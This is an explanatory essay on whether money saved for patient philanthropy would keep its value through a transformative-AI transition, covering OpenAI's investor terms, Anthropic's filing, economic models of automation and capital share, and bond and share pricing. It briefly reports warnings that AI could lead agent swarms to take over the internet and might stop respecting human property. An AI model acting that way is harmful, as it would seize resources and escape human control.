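# Would Savings Held for Altruistic Use Keep Their Value Through a Transformative-AI Transition?

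## What does it mean for savings to survive a transformative-AI transition?

Some people who plan to give their money away keep it in bank deposits, bonds and shares for now because they believe it will do more good later. Advanced AI complicates this plan because they may end up spending the money in an economy very unlike the one in which they saved it. Their investments might lose their value, someone might take them, or the donors might still have the money but find nothing useful left to spend it on.

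OpenAI once warned investors on its website that it might be hard to tell "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", and advised them to think of their stake "in the spirit of a donation". NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reprinted the notice. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, as quoted in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025). TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* traced the warning to the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit business, and OpenAI wrote in 2019 that its investor and employee paperwork opened with similar warnings in big purple boxes.

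This notice is thin evidence about the future of money. Companies write such notices to protect themselves from disappointed investors, and this one appeared alongside reminders that OpenAI might never make a profit. But the contracts did contain matching terms, under which an investor's claim could lapse because the technology had succeeded. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre for nonprofit law at UCLA, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that OpenAI capped what investors could earn (at 100 times the investment, in Microsoft's case) and that their rights to profits and technology would end once the nonprofit's board declared that AGI had arrived.

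OpenAI has since replaced those contracts. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every equity holder now owns the same ordinary stock under an arrangement dating from October 2025. The page has no warning about money. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public a year later. It told prospective buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the filing of its rival SpaceX (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

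### Why some donors wait

The case for holding money back, or patient philanthropy, owes most to the economist Philip Trammell, who developed it at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. It starts from compound growth. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of $1,000 growing at 5% a year to $125,000 after a century (the exact figure is nearer $131,500) and $17 million after two. The argument also needs a difference in patience, since anyone can earn that growth. Most people prefer benefits sooner merely because they come sooner, which economists call pure time preference. A donor who counts people equally whenever they live does not share this preference. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, studied such a donor funding a public good alongside less patient funders, whose spending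 shifts in response to the donor's. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, found that in a variety of circumstances the patient funders invest everything they have for long periods before spending any of it.

How fast should a patient donor spend, then? The essay *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula for a donor whose spending brings diminishing returns of a standard kind. The donor spends this fraction of the portfolio each year:

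(rη − r + δ) / η

Here r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which the donor discounts the future, and η measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as spending increases. When η equals 1, r drops out and the fraction to spend each year is δ. A yearly chance of losing the whole fund works like an addition to δ, so a donor who doubts that the savings will survive should give faster. For example, a hypothetical donor with η = 1 and a discount rate of 1% a year spends 1% of the fund annually. If the donor also sees a 4% chance each year of losing everything, the right rate is about 5%.

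The case for saving now to give later is disputed even in a stable world. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* describes a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people now through GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash transfers. If the recipients put it all in an index fund returning 7% a year, their portfolios would be worth $8.68 trillion by 2126. The recipients can therefore do the waiting themselves, and if they would rather spend the money, a donor who withholds it is overruling them. A patient donor can answer that the people of 2126 have no say in what today's recipients decide. But both arguments assume a hundred years of steady returns, with the same funds and property law at the end as at the beginning, which is a lot to assume if transformative AI arrives in that time.

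### Transformative AI, and where things stood in late 2026

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition concerns AI's effect rather than its ability, which is what the term AGI describes. The effect matters for savings because a system that could do most jobs but that nobody used would leave most portfolios worth about the same. The transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to doing most of it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) put world output at about $100 trillion a year and estimated that AGI could raise it tenfold or more. The probability given in the paper's title now looks far too low.

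Ortutay noted that by late 2026 AI systems were solving problems beyond human capacity. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and read Anthropic as telling investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

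The economic footprint was still small by comparison. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, which is less than 0.1% of that $100 trillion. Revenue had grown 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered a slow quarter. At that rate, it would more than quadruple in a year.

### What a saver actually owns

Nearly all financial savings are claims, meaning legal rights to money, income or control. A bank deposit is a claim on the bank. A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. The borrower, a government or company, pays interest on fixed dates and repays the loan at the end. The bondholder receives only the promised amount, however rich the borrower becomes.

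A share is part-ownership of a company. Shareholders are entitled to what remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes, which may be nothing and has no upper limit. Shares usually carry votes too, but a company can separate voting rights from economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one such arrangement. The Class A stock offered to the public has economic rights and one vote per share. A single Class F share, held by a company that the co-founders organised, has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no economic rights. A trust holds Class T stock, which also has no economic rights, and elects a majority of the board. An altruist who buys Class A stock therefore gets part of Anthropic's profits but almost no influence over what Anthropic does.

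The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. If a deposit pays 5% and prices rise 3%, the saver can buy about 2% more at the end of the year. When the real rate rises, existing bonds lose value, because buyers will pay less for a fixed future sum if new loans offer a higher return. For example, a bond that promises a single inflation-protected payment of $1,000 in thirty years is worth about $552 today if the real rate is 2%, and about $174 if it is 6%.

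### The five links

Money saved now can do good after the transition only if five conditions all hold: the asset keeps its price, someone honours the legal claim to it, the holder can still direct the money, the money can still buy something, and what it buys matters.

If a boom in AI investment pushed the real interest rate from 2% to 6%, the price of the thirty-year bond would fall by 68%, even if the borrower never missed a payment. A donor who held the bond for the full thirty years would still collect the $1,000, but one who needed to spend during the transition would have to sell at the lower price.

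Whether the claim will be honoured is harder to judge, and OpenAI's nonprofit is the best recent case. Under the 2019 contracts, all returns above the investors' caps belonged to the nonprofit. *Not for Private Gain*, whose signatories include legal experts and former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a restructuring that put both this claim and the nonprofit's control of the company at risk. Investors were pushing for the change. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that $6.6 billion raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company without profit caps.

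OpenAI's October 2025 deal with the two attorneys general left the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, with the power to appoint the company's board. The charity also received a 26% stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, and a warrant (a right to more shares if the price rises far enough). The deal removed the caps, and with them the charity's right to everything above them. Mowshowitz condemned the deal in the title of *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. A defender could answer that the charity kept control and gained a stake that it can value and may one day sell. On either view, parties with money to offer renegotiated the charity's claim without any government seizing it, while the charity still existed and its regulators were watching. That should worry anyone whose plan depends on a contract staying as written for decades.

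A holder can have undisputed ownership of savings and still be unable to use them. Chan Loui discussed this risk in an 80,000 Hours interview before OpenAI's restructuring. A charity that received only OpenAI shares, locked up for years, would be wealthy on paper but have little cash for grants. In an ordinary decade this would be a nuisance, but if the most important decisions fall within a few years, the shares could stay locked up until all of them had been made.

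A joke by the finance columnist Matt Levine, reproduced in Willison (2023), illustrates the fourth link. In Levine's hypothetical, OpenAI's board builds a benign superintelligence and pays investors their capped return. The superintelligence then solves humanity's problems, so nobody lacks anything and capitalism ends. OpenAI has honoured every contract, but the investors have little use for their money. In a grimmer version, computing power and land remain scarce, but governments allocate them without accepting bids.

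Finally, a fund reserved for AI safety research might pay out only after the most powerful systems are already built and running. It could still hire researchers and rent computers, but their work would come too late to change those systems, so the fund would not achieve its purpose. Philosophers who ask whether the present is the hinge of history, an unusually influential time, are asking about this link between what money buys and what it achieves on the largest scale.

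Because the links work in sequence, moderate doubts about each one can make the whole chain unlikely to hold. If, for illustration, each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. Saving may still be worthwhile at low odds, since the fund may have grown enormously in the cases where it survives.

### Purchasing power and wealth share

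Savings can keep their value in absolute purchasing power, which is the quantity of goods and services a fund can buy, or in wealth share, which is the fund's fraction of the world's total wealth. These can move in opposite directions. If a fund's purchasing power grows tenfold through the transition while world wealth grows a hundredfold, its wealth share falls by 90%. This is called dilution. The owner has lost no purchasing power, but most of the new wealth belongs to other people.

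OpenAI's nonprofit illustrates the gap with larger numbers. Mowshowitz discusses a scenario in which the company is worth $30.9 trillion, but warns that nobody can base a valuation on it. Under the old caps, the overwhelming majority of that would have gone to the nonprofit. Its 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before counting the warrant or dilution from new shares. That is about sixty times what the stake was worth in October 2025, but a far smaller share of the company's value than the nonprofit would have received under the caps.

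The right measure of whether an altruist's savings keep their value depends on what the money is for. Absolute purchasing power matters for a donor who wants to pay for vaccines or send cash to poor families. If AI makes medicine cheap, a fund whose share of total wealth has collapsed may still treat more patients than its founder hoped. Wealth share matters when donors bid against others for something whose supply does not grow, such as land, political influence, or a say in how people use the resources that AI opens up. A donor who has become ten times richer will be outbid by rivals who have become a hundred times richer. Wealth share also matters for patient philanthropy, because part of its appeal is that a fund that waits can grow large relative to funders who spend sooner.

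People disagree widely about how the transition would affect savings. Some expect it to upend ownership, because governments might seize or rewrite claims or AI systems might stop respecting human property. Others expect capital to become decisive, because the owners of the machines would collect the income that workers earn today. That prediction depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Still others think that money will matter much less than the direction the transition takes, so a modest sum spent on steering it now is worth more than a much larger sum afterwards. Someone could hold all of these views at once, since people would have a stronger motive to seize capital if it became more decisive.

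## Does capital gain when AI can do people's work?

The prediction that AI will make capital decisive is more than a decade old. Capital means everything productive other than people's work, such as factories, computers and land. Many savings are claims on capital, directly or indirectly.

### Why ownership might become decisive

*Machine intelligence and capital*, a 2014 piece by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, begins with a model of wealth that he admits is naive. In this model, whoever controls resources today controls what they produce tomorrow. Some owners spend their proceeds and others reinvest them, so the most patient owners slowly end up with nearly everything. Someone who received 1% of the world's resources and reinvested all the proceeds could keep at least that share for a very long time.

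The naive model has not fit history, since the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today. Christiano attributes this to people having been the most valuable resource, because even the richest owner has little control over what the next generation will do or care about. Machines are easier to control. If cheap machine intelligence pushed wages below subsistence, the naive model would fit much better, and the distribution of wealth soon after human-level AI arrived might last a very long time. Christiano thought this plausible but far from certain.

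In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the blogger L Rudolf L adds that money would buy more than it does now. According to the essay, rich buyers struggle to hire exceptional people because they cannot tell who is exceptional and because such people often care about something other than pay. For example, Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and employs almost as many people, yet SpaceX has dominated it. (The essay also claims that SpaceX had less money, which one commenter disputes.) AI would remove this difficulty, since anyone who could pay for the chips could run copies of the best AI researcher.

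That would help a donor who has money but cannot find good people to fund. But everyone else's money would gain the same power, so the donor would be no better able to outbid rival buyers. L Rudolf L, who later explained that the essay was not meant as advice on saving, was mainly worried that governments would have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer needed.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the most detailed version of the argument. It responds to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when rich people accumulate hammers, the return on hammers falls and wages rise. But if robots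 can swing the hammers, this correction stops. Without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition and saved the most afterward, or to their heirs.

Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and charitable trusts, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Interest rates in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than that, so a foundation could follow the rule and still grow quickly.

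If they are right, patient philanthropy would become far more powerful than it has ever been. But the prediction is both that capital will receive a larger share of income and that each unit of capital will earn a high return, and either could happen without the other.

### A larger share can come with a lower return

The capital share is the fraction of national income paid to owners of capital instead of to workers. Economists often study it with this production function:

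Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight on capital. The exponent ρ determines how easily capital can replace labour, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When σ is close to zero, firms need capital and labour in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is very large, firms can easily substitute one for the other.

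If markets are competitive, the capital share is aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]. As people accumulate capital, this share rises if σ is above 1, because ρ is then positive and K^ρ grows. It falls if σ is below 1, because ρ is then negative.

Suppose a = 0.35 and L = 1, and capital grows from 1 to 100 while the number of workers stays the same.

| | K = 1 | K = 100, σ = 2 | K = 100, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
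| Output | 1 | 17.2 | 1.53 |
| Capital share | 35% | 84% | 0.5% |
| Return on one more unit of capital | 0.35 | 0.145 | 0.00008 |
| Wage | 0.65 | 2.70 | 1.52 |

With σ = 2, capital's share of income rises from 35% to 84%, but each unit of capital earns only about 41% of what a unit earned before. Owners as a group still earn far more because they have a hundred times as many units. Workers' share falls from 65% to 16%, although the wage quadruples. Trammell and Ho (2026) similarly warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that the capital share may rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain.

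If a saver owns 1% of the original capital and spends all the income from it while other people build the 99 new units, the saver's income falls by 59% and their share of all capital falls from 1% to 0.01%. This dilution happens even in the case where capital "wins". To avoid it, the saver has to reinvest about as fast as everyone else.

The figures in the table are gross, so wear and obsolescence reduce the owner's return further. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips, the main hardware for AI, lose 30% of their value each year, while the old rule of thumb for capital in general was 5% to 10%. An owner who earned 14.5% a year on an asset that lost 30% of its value a year would lose money.

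Small savers may also earn less than the average return. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Unlike large investors, most people cannot buy into those companies while they are growing fastest.

### How easily machines have replaced workers so far

Nearly all the evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that supports a mean estimate of 0.3, and newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7.

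In a reply to critics, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, Piketty said that an elasticity slightly above 1 would be enough to produce the recent rise in the capital share. But he found other explanations more plausible, including weaker trade unions and competition between countries for investors.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht responds directly to Trammell and Patel. He points to the same low estimates and notes that, as societies accumulated capital, returns used to fall fast enough to stop capital's share from exploding. This is good evidence against Piketty's account of the past. It has less force against Trammell and Patel, because they accept it and are arguing about machines that, unlike those the estimates describe, would not need people to run them.

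The labour share, the part of national income that does not go to capital, has been stable over the long run. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, one speaker says it has been roughly 60% for many hundreds of years and finds it incredibly surprising that it stayed there through the Industrial Revolution.

Labour's share of income has fallen recently, at least in American business. In the figures Jones and Tonetti use for US private business, labour received 65% of income in 1950, 67% in both 1975 and 2000, and 58% in 2023. Trammell and Patel mention a capital share as high as 44% for US businesses outside farming, which would leave labour with 56%, but they add that the capital share of the whole economy is lower and has changed less. Generative AI can explain very little of the decline up to 2023, because ChatGPT was released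 only at the end of 2022.

Computers are a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping to get rich by owning AI hardware. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US private business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the price of computing fell even faster than its use grew, so customers got most of the benefit. These figures come from a 2024 data release, so they miss most of the AI investment boom and could look different now.

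### When machines can build more machines

The return fell in the worked example because adding machines left fewer people per machine. With σ = 2 it can never fall below 0.1225, however much capital people add, but with σ = 0.5 it falls towards zero. If that minimum return is higher than the rate at which machines wear out, machines can produce enough to replace themselves and build more, so capital can keep growing even if the workforce does not.

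Trammell and Patel compare capital that can do people's work to self-replicating robot factories, though no single factory would need to copy itself as long as the whole supply chain could. In the extreme case, a machine can do anything a person can, and the production function becomes Y = A(K + L), where Y is output, A is productivity, K is capital and L is labor. The return on capital is then A, however many machines there are. A better machine raises output and also speeds up the copying, which permanently raises the growth rate. Trammell and Patel take the steady growth of rich countries over the past few centuries as a sign that the world has not yet reached this point.

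*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which all human work is split into small tasks, ranked by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. As computers improve, machines can do harder tasks. In any task that machines can do, a unit of capital can replace a unit of labour. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so tasks that lag behind hold back total output.

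While capital is plentiful relative to the tasks that machines can do, labour is scarce and a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital. This ends when the share of tasks that machines can do passes K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. There is then too little capital to do all those tasks, so people do some of them too, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. The model starts with K = 4.6 and L = 1, which puts the threshold at about 82% of tasks. Investment raises the threshold, so what happens to wages depends on whether investors build capital faster than AI becomes able to do new tasks.

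Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios for automation. If the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year, wages and output grow much as they have in rich countries. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, and the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks that it cannot do. Wages also collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make human work scarce again.

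Under their parameters, the annual return on capital after depreciation rises from about 6% at the start to 40% after the collapse, while the wage falls to little more than a third of its starting level. The economy as a whole then grows by 18% a year, so a donor's fund that reinvested all its returns would grow 22 percentage points faster and double its share of wealth every three or four years.

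The 40% return is the productivity parameter A, which Korinek and Suh set at 0.5, minus 10% depreciation, so it should not be taken as a forecast. In their model, wages collapse under full automation however much people save, but the size of the return depends entirely on the choice of A. The model also has no taxes, no theft and only one type of household.

The high return may not last either. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, capital accumulates until its return falls to the lowest level at which people will keep investing. Growth then stops, and with their parameters the return is 4% a year after depreciation. They expect something similar for computing power, which may earn very high returns while it is scarce, possibly for a long time, and then earn the ordinary return on capital. Such limits could be far off. Trammell and Patel put natural resources'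 share of world income at only about 5% today and see few signs of a rebound.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He assumes that AI will be able to do any valuable work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work grows or its price rises without limit. Producing energy and moving goods are likely examples. Output can keep growing even if the amount of other work, perhaps hospitality or crafts, stays fixed.

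In Restrepo's model, the economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks, but people may still do some of the other work. They still earn something because their work frees computing power for other uses, but no one can earn more than it would cost to replace them with a computer. If renting enough computing power to do an accountant's job costs $40,000 a year, an accountant can earn at most $40,000. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing power but wages do not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

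How soon would this happen? Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers combined can perform about 10^21. On those estimates, eight billion brains have at least 8,000 times the computing power of the world's computers. At the average pace of growth since 2007, computers would need about twenty years to match all those brains, even using the lowest estimate per brain. It could happen much sooner if AI needs less computing power than a brain to do the same job, or if the AI boom speeds up data-centre construction.

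In Restrepo's model, as in the worked example, a larger share of income for owners doesn't guarantee a higher return on each unit they own. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, the return on each unit falls as the supply grows, until it settles at a constant level. Owners of computing power as a group end up with nearly all income, but an owner who never adds to a fixed stock of chips falls steadily behind. If AI software limits automation instead, the return can jump whenever a breakthrough opens up new work for the existing chips.

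Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse under full automation, whereas Restrepo proves that workers' total pay will be at least as high as it was before AGI. In Restrepo's proof, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least as much as they could earn there. The two results are compatible because Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power at all, and the wage after the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is also what people would earn if machines could do no tasks. Workers could therefore still lose the part of today's wages that they owe to the machines they already use. Restrepo's result also holds only if there is no other scarce resource, such as land, that the AI economy could bid away from the people in the zone.

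### The tasks that hold everything back

Jones and Tonetti also assume that a machine can fully replace a person within a task. Their model differs in how much the remaining tasks limit output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes each task a weak link, meaning that the scarcest task limits how much the economy can produce.

Suppose that AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy. In their model, output would be multiplied by

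(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI did half of all the work that people now do, or about a third of the economy, and did it infinitely well, output would rise by just under a fifth. If the AI's owners had to compete with each other, the price of those tasks would fall to zero, and so would the share of income the owners earned from them. A company with a monopoly could keep some of the gain.

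According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's long-run share of income depends almost entirely on the last few tasks left to automate. If machines eventually do every task, the capital share rises to 100%. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, it eventually falls to zero, because machines become so abundant that all the income goes to the people who do the remaining 3%. In an intermediate case, where the fraction of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the capital share stays at about 37%. They suggest people may keep some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

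So Jones and Tonetti disagree with Trammell and Patel about when full automation would matter, not about what it would do. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, average income in 2060 will be only 13% above its existing trend. Economic growth would look the same for about 75 years whether or not machines eventually did everything, so a donor might never learn from growth figures which future was coming. If machines instead improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in their model passes 6% a year by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060.

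These dates depend on a weak estimate of how fast firms automated tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti got it by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". Their main result for private business is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If firms actually automated at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

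Critics who expect faster progress dispute the predicted speed more than the reasoning. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts AI researchers, who expect large economic effects within decades or even years, with economists whose papers suggest output 4% higher by 2040, and attributes most of the gap to beliefs about weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones considers. Neither side has a good precedent, because past automation is a poor guide to AI systems that in late 2026 were already solving problems beyond human ability but could not yet rewire a house.

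Even full automation might fall short of what Trammell and Patel describe if people insist on buying from other people. Trammell and Patel reply that machines do not have to take every job, as long as customers find machine-made goods a reasonable enough substitute that they do not shift most of their spending to human-made ones as machine output becomes plentiful. Trammell concedes that spending on new kinds of goods might slow capital-driven growth or block it for a time. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep rising even when machines could do everything.

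Bottlenecks also affect who gets paid before growth speeds up. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Until then, according to the slides for Jones's talk *AI and Economic Future*, the bottlenecks earn high returns because they are scarce, and the scarce input is talented people. A donor cannot buy shares in other people's talent, so if the bottleneck lasts for decades, a fund invested in machines might earn ordinary returns while the salaries of the researchers it was saving to hire kept rising.

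## Which assets would keep their value if ownership is respected?

Even if governments and courts keep enforcing property rights throughout the transition, savers could lose most of their money, because the law protects their ownership of an asset but not its price. The same boom would affect the prices of government bonds, carmakers' shares and computer chips very differently.

### Keeping pace with the world's wealth

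A fund that starts with wealth W(0) and earns a return r, compounded continuously, has W(0)·exp(rT) after T years. If world wealth starts at V(0) and grows at rate g, it reaches V(0)·exp(gT). Dividing one by the other gives the fund's wealth share, s:

s(T) = s(0)·exp[(r − g)T]

Suppose the fund earns 20% a year for ten years while world wealth grows 30% a year, both compounded continuously. The fund grows about 7.4-fold and world wealth about 20-fold, so the fund's share of world wealth falls to 37% of what it was. A donor who bids against other rich people for land would lose almost two-thirds of their bidding power. The 20% is after taxes, fees and grants, so a foundation that pays out 5% of its assets each year has to subtract about five percentage points from its return before grants.

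World wealth can grow faster than a fund that earns the average return on existing assets, because people also add new wealth by starting companies and saving from their wages. If the fund spends nothing, its share of world wealth rises only when other owners spend more than these people add. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, wages are low and nobody founds companies, so a fund that reinvests everything gains share quickly. New companies such as Anthropic, founded in 2021, tend to reduce the fund's share.

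### Cash and bonds

Banknotes and accounts that pay no interest hold a fixed number of dollars, so they lose value when prices rise and gain value if AI makes goods cheaper overall. Many central banks aim for inflation of about 2% a year, which would reduce the purchasing power of cash by 18% over ten years. Short-term government debt and deposits that pay interest do better when interest rates rise, because the saver soon earns the new rate. They also suit a donor who may need to spend at short notice.

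A long-term bond locks in the old rate. A zero-coupon bond, for example, pays no interest, only a single sum at the end, say $100 in thirty years. Its yield is the annual return a buyer would earn by holding it until then. At a yield of 2%, the price is 100/1.02³⁰, or about $55. If the yield rises to 10%, the price falls to 100/1.10³⁰, or about $6, and the holder loses about 90% of the bond's market value.

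The yield might rise because lenders expect inflation or because the real interest rate has gone up. Suppose, again for illustration, that lenders at first expect no inflation, so the whole 2% is a real return. They might then expect inflation of about 7.8% a year and demand a 10% yield to keep the same real return. Or inflation might stay at zero while companies compete so hard for money to build data centres that they offer lenders a real return of 10%. The table assumes that the new rates last for the full thirty years.

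| | Inflation rises to 7.8% | Real rate rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the bond just after the change | $6 | $6 |
| What the final $100 buys, in today's money | $10 | $100 |
| What $55 in short-term loans would have grown to, in today's money | $100 | $963 |

Inflation permanently destroys most of the bond's purchasing power. If the real rate rises instead, someone who holds the bond to maturity still gets everything the borrower promised, but has about a tenth of what they would have had from lending short-term. Inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, protect savers from inflation but not from rising real rates. A thirty-year one would lose 90% of its price if its real yield rose from 2% to 10%.

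In the models of automation, the main risk to bonds is a rise in real interest rates. If the real rate matched the illustrative 40% return in Korinek and Suh's model, the $100 bond would be worth less than one cent. Inflation is harder to predict, because AI could make many goods cheaper while an investment boom raises the price of electricity and construction. Borrowers gain what bondholders lose, so a donor with a long fixed-rate mortgage would benefit from higher real rates or higher inflation. Holders of company bonds also risk AI putting the borrower out of business.

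### How shareholders can lose in a boom

Shares have no fixed payment, so their owners can benefit from growth. But higher interest rates hurt them too, because investors then demand a higher return from shares. A standard formula for the price of a share is

P = D / (k − h)

where D is next year's dividend, k is the annual return that investors require, and h is the rate at which dividends grow. Suppose that D is $4, k is 7% and h is 2%. The share is worth $80. If a boom raises the required return to 15% and dividend growth to 10%, it is still worth $80. If the required return rises but this company's dividends keep growing at 2%, it is worth only $31. The company has done exactly as well as before, and its shareholders have lost more than 60%.

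Something similar may have happened when computers arrived. *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) argues that American share prices fell from the late 1960s because investors realised that older technologies had little growth left or that information technology would replace them. The companies that profited from the new technology lifted the market only in the 1980s. Many of those companies were small and private at first, or did not exist yet, so ordinary shareholders held older companies that were about to lose value and could not yet invest in their successors.

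Jovanovic (2000) reports in *Technology and the Stock Market* that the total value of the US stock market fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, stayed there for about ten years, and reached 132% by 1996. But companies already on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise between 1981 and 1996. Those companies did not include Microsoft, which went public in 1986.

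Shareholders can lose money long before a new technology changes the economy. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) presents a model in which new capital destroys old capital only after a delay, but the price of old capital falls right away because investors anticipate this. A donor who waits to sell old-economy shares until AI starts to displace those companies might therefore be too late to avoid the loss.

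Jovanovic offers suggestive evidence that investors in 1973 foresaw the personal computer. Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, and shares in the sectors that relied most on information technology fell hardest in the crash. Small companies' shares also outperformed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982. Jovanovic found that shares in oil-intensive sectors did no worse than others, which counts against the usual explanation for the crash, the rise in oil prices. However, Jovanovic's list of rival explanations leaves out the high inflation of the 1970s, and Jovanovic acknowledges that the American data cover only one transition from an old economy to a new one. A working-paper version, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000), nevertheless predicts the same fall and rise after any major technological shift.

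AI differs from that case because some of the largest listed companies, including Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's owner), are building it. Someone who holds a broad share index today therefore owns more of the new technology than someone who held one in 1970 did.

#### Displacement risk

*The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2009) presents a general model of this problem. New products raise total output but compete with old ones, so existing companies earn less. Existing companies create some of the new products, but new entrepreneurs create the rest, and today's savers cannot buy shares in companies that do not exist yet. Innovation therefore exposes savers to "displacement risk", and in the model the share of output that goes to today's companies eventually falls towards zero.

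Savers can partly protect themselves by owning the existing companies that innovate most, since those companies gain when innovation speeds up. In the model, investors accept lower average returns in exchange for this protection. This matches the well-known pattern that "growth" shares, which are expensive relative to the company's current business, have earned less on average than cheap "value" shares.

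Gârleanu and colleagues tested the model by comparing how much different generations of households consumed. If innovation takes wealth from older generations, the consumption gap between generations should move with the gap between the returns on value and growth shares, and it did. The test is indirect, because other things can also make one generation richer than another.

*Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) measures displacement in a way that applies more easily to a donor's fund. Dividends per share of the S&P 500 grew about 2% a year more slowly than total dividends in the American economy, mainly because new companies kept entering the index. When a company enters, an investor who wants to keep owning the whole market has to sell a little of every other holding to buy its shares.

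A gap of 2% a year for fifty years reduces a share as much as the 10% gap in the wealth-share example did in ten. A fund that held the index and spent all its dividends would have ended with about 37% of its original share of total dividends. A fund that received dividends worth 2% of its value each year and reinvested them would have roughly kept its share.

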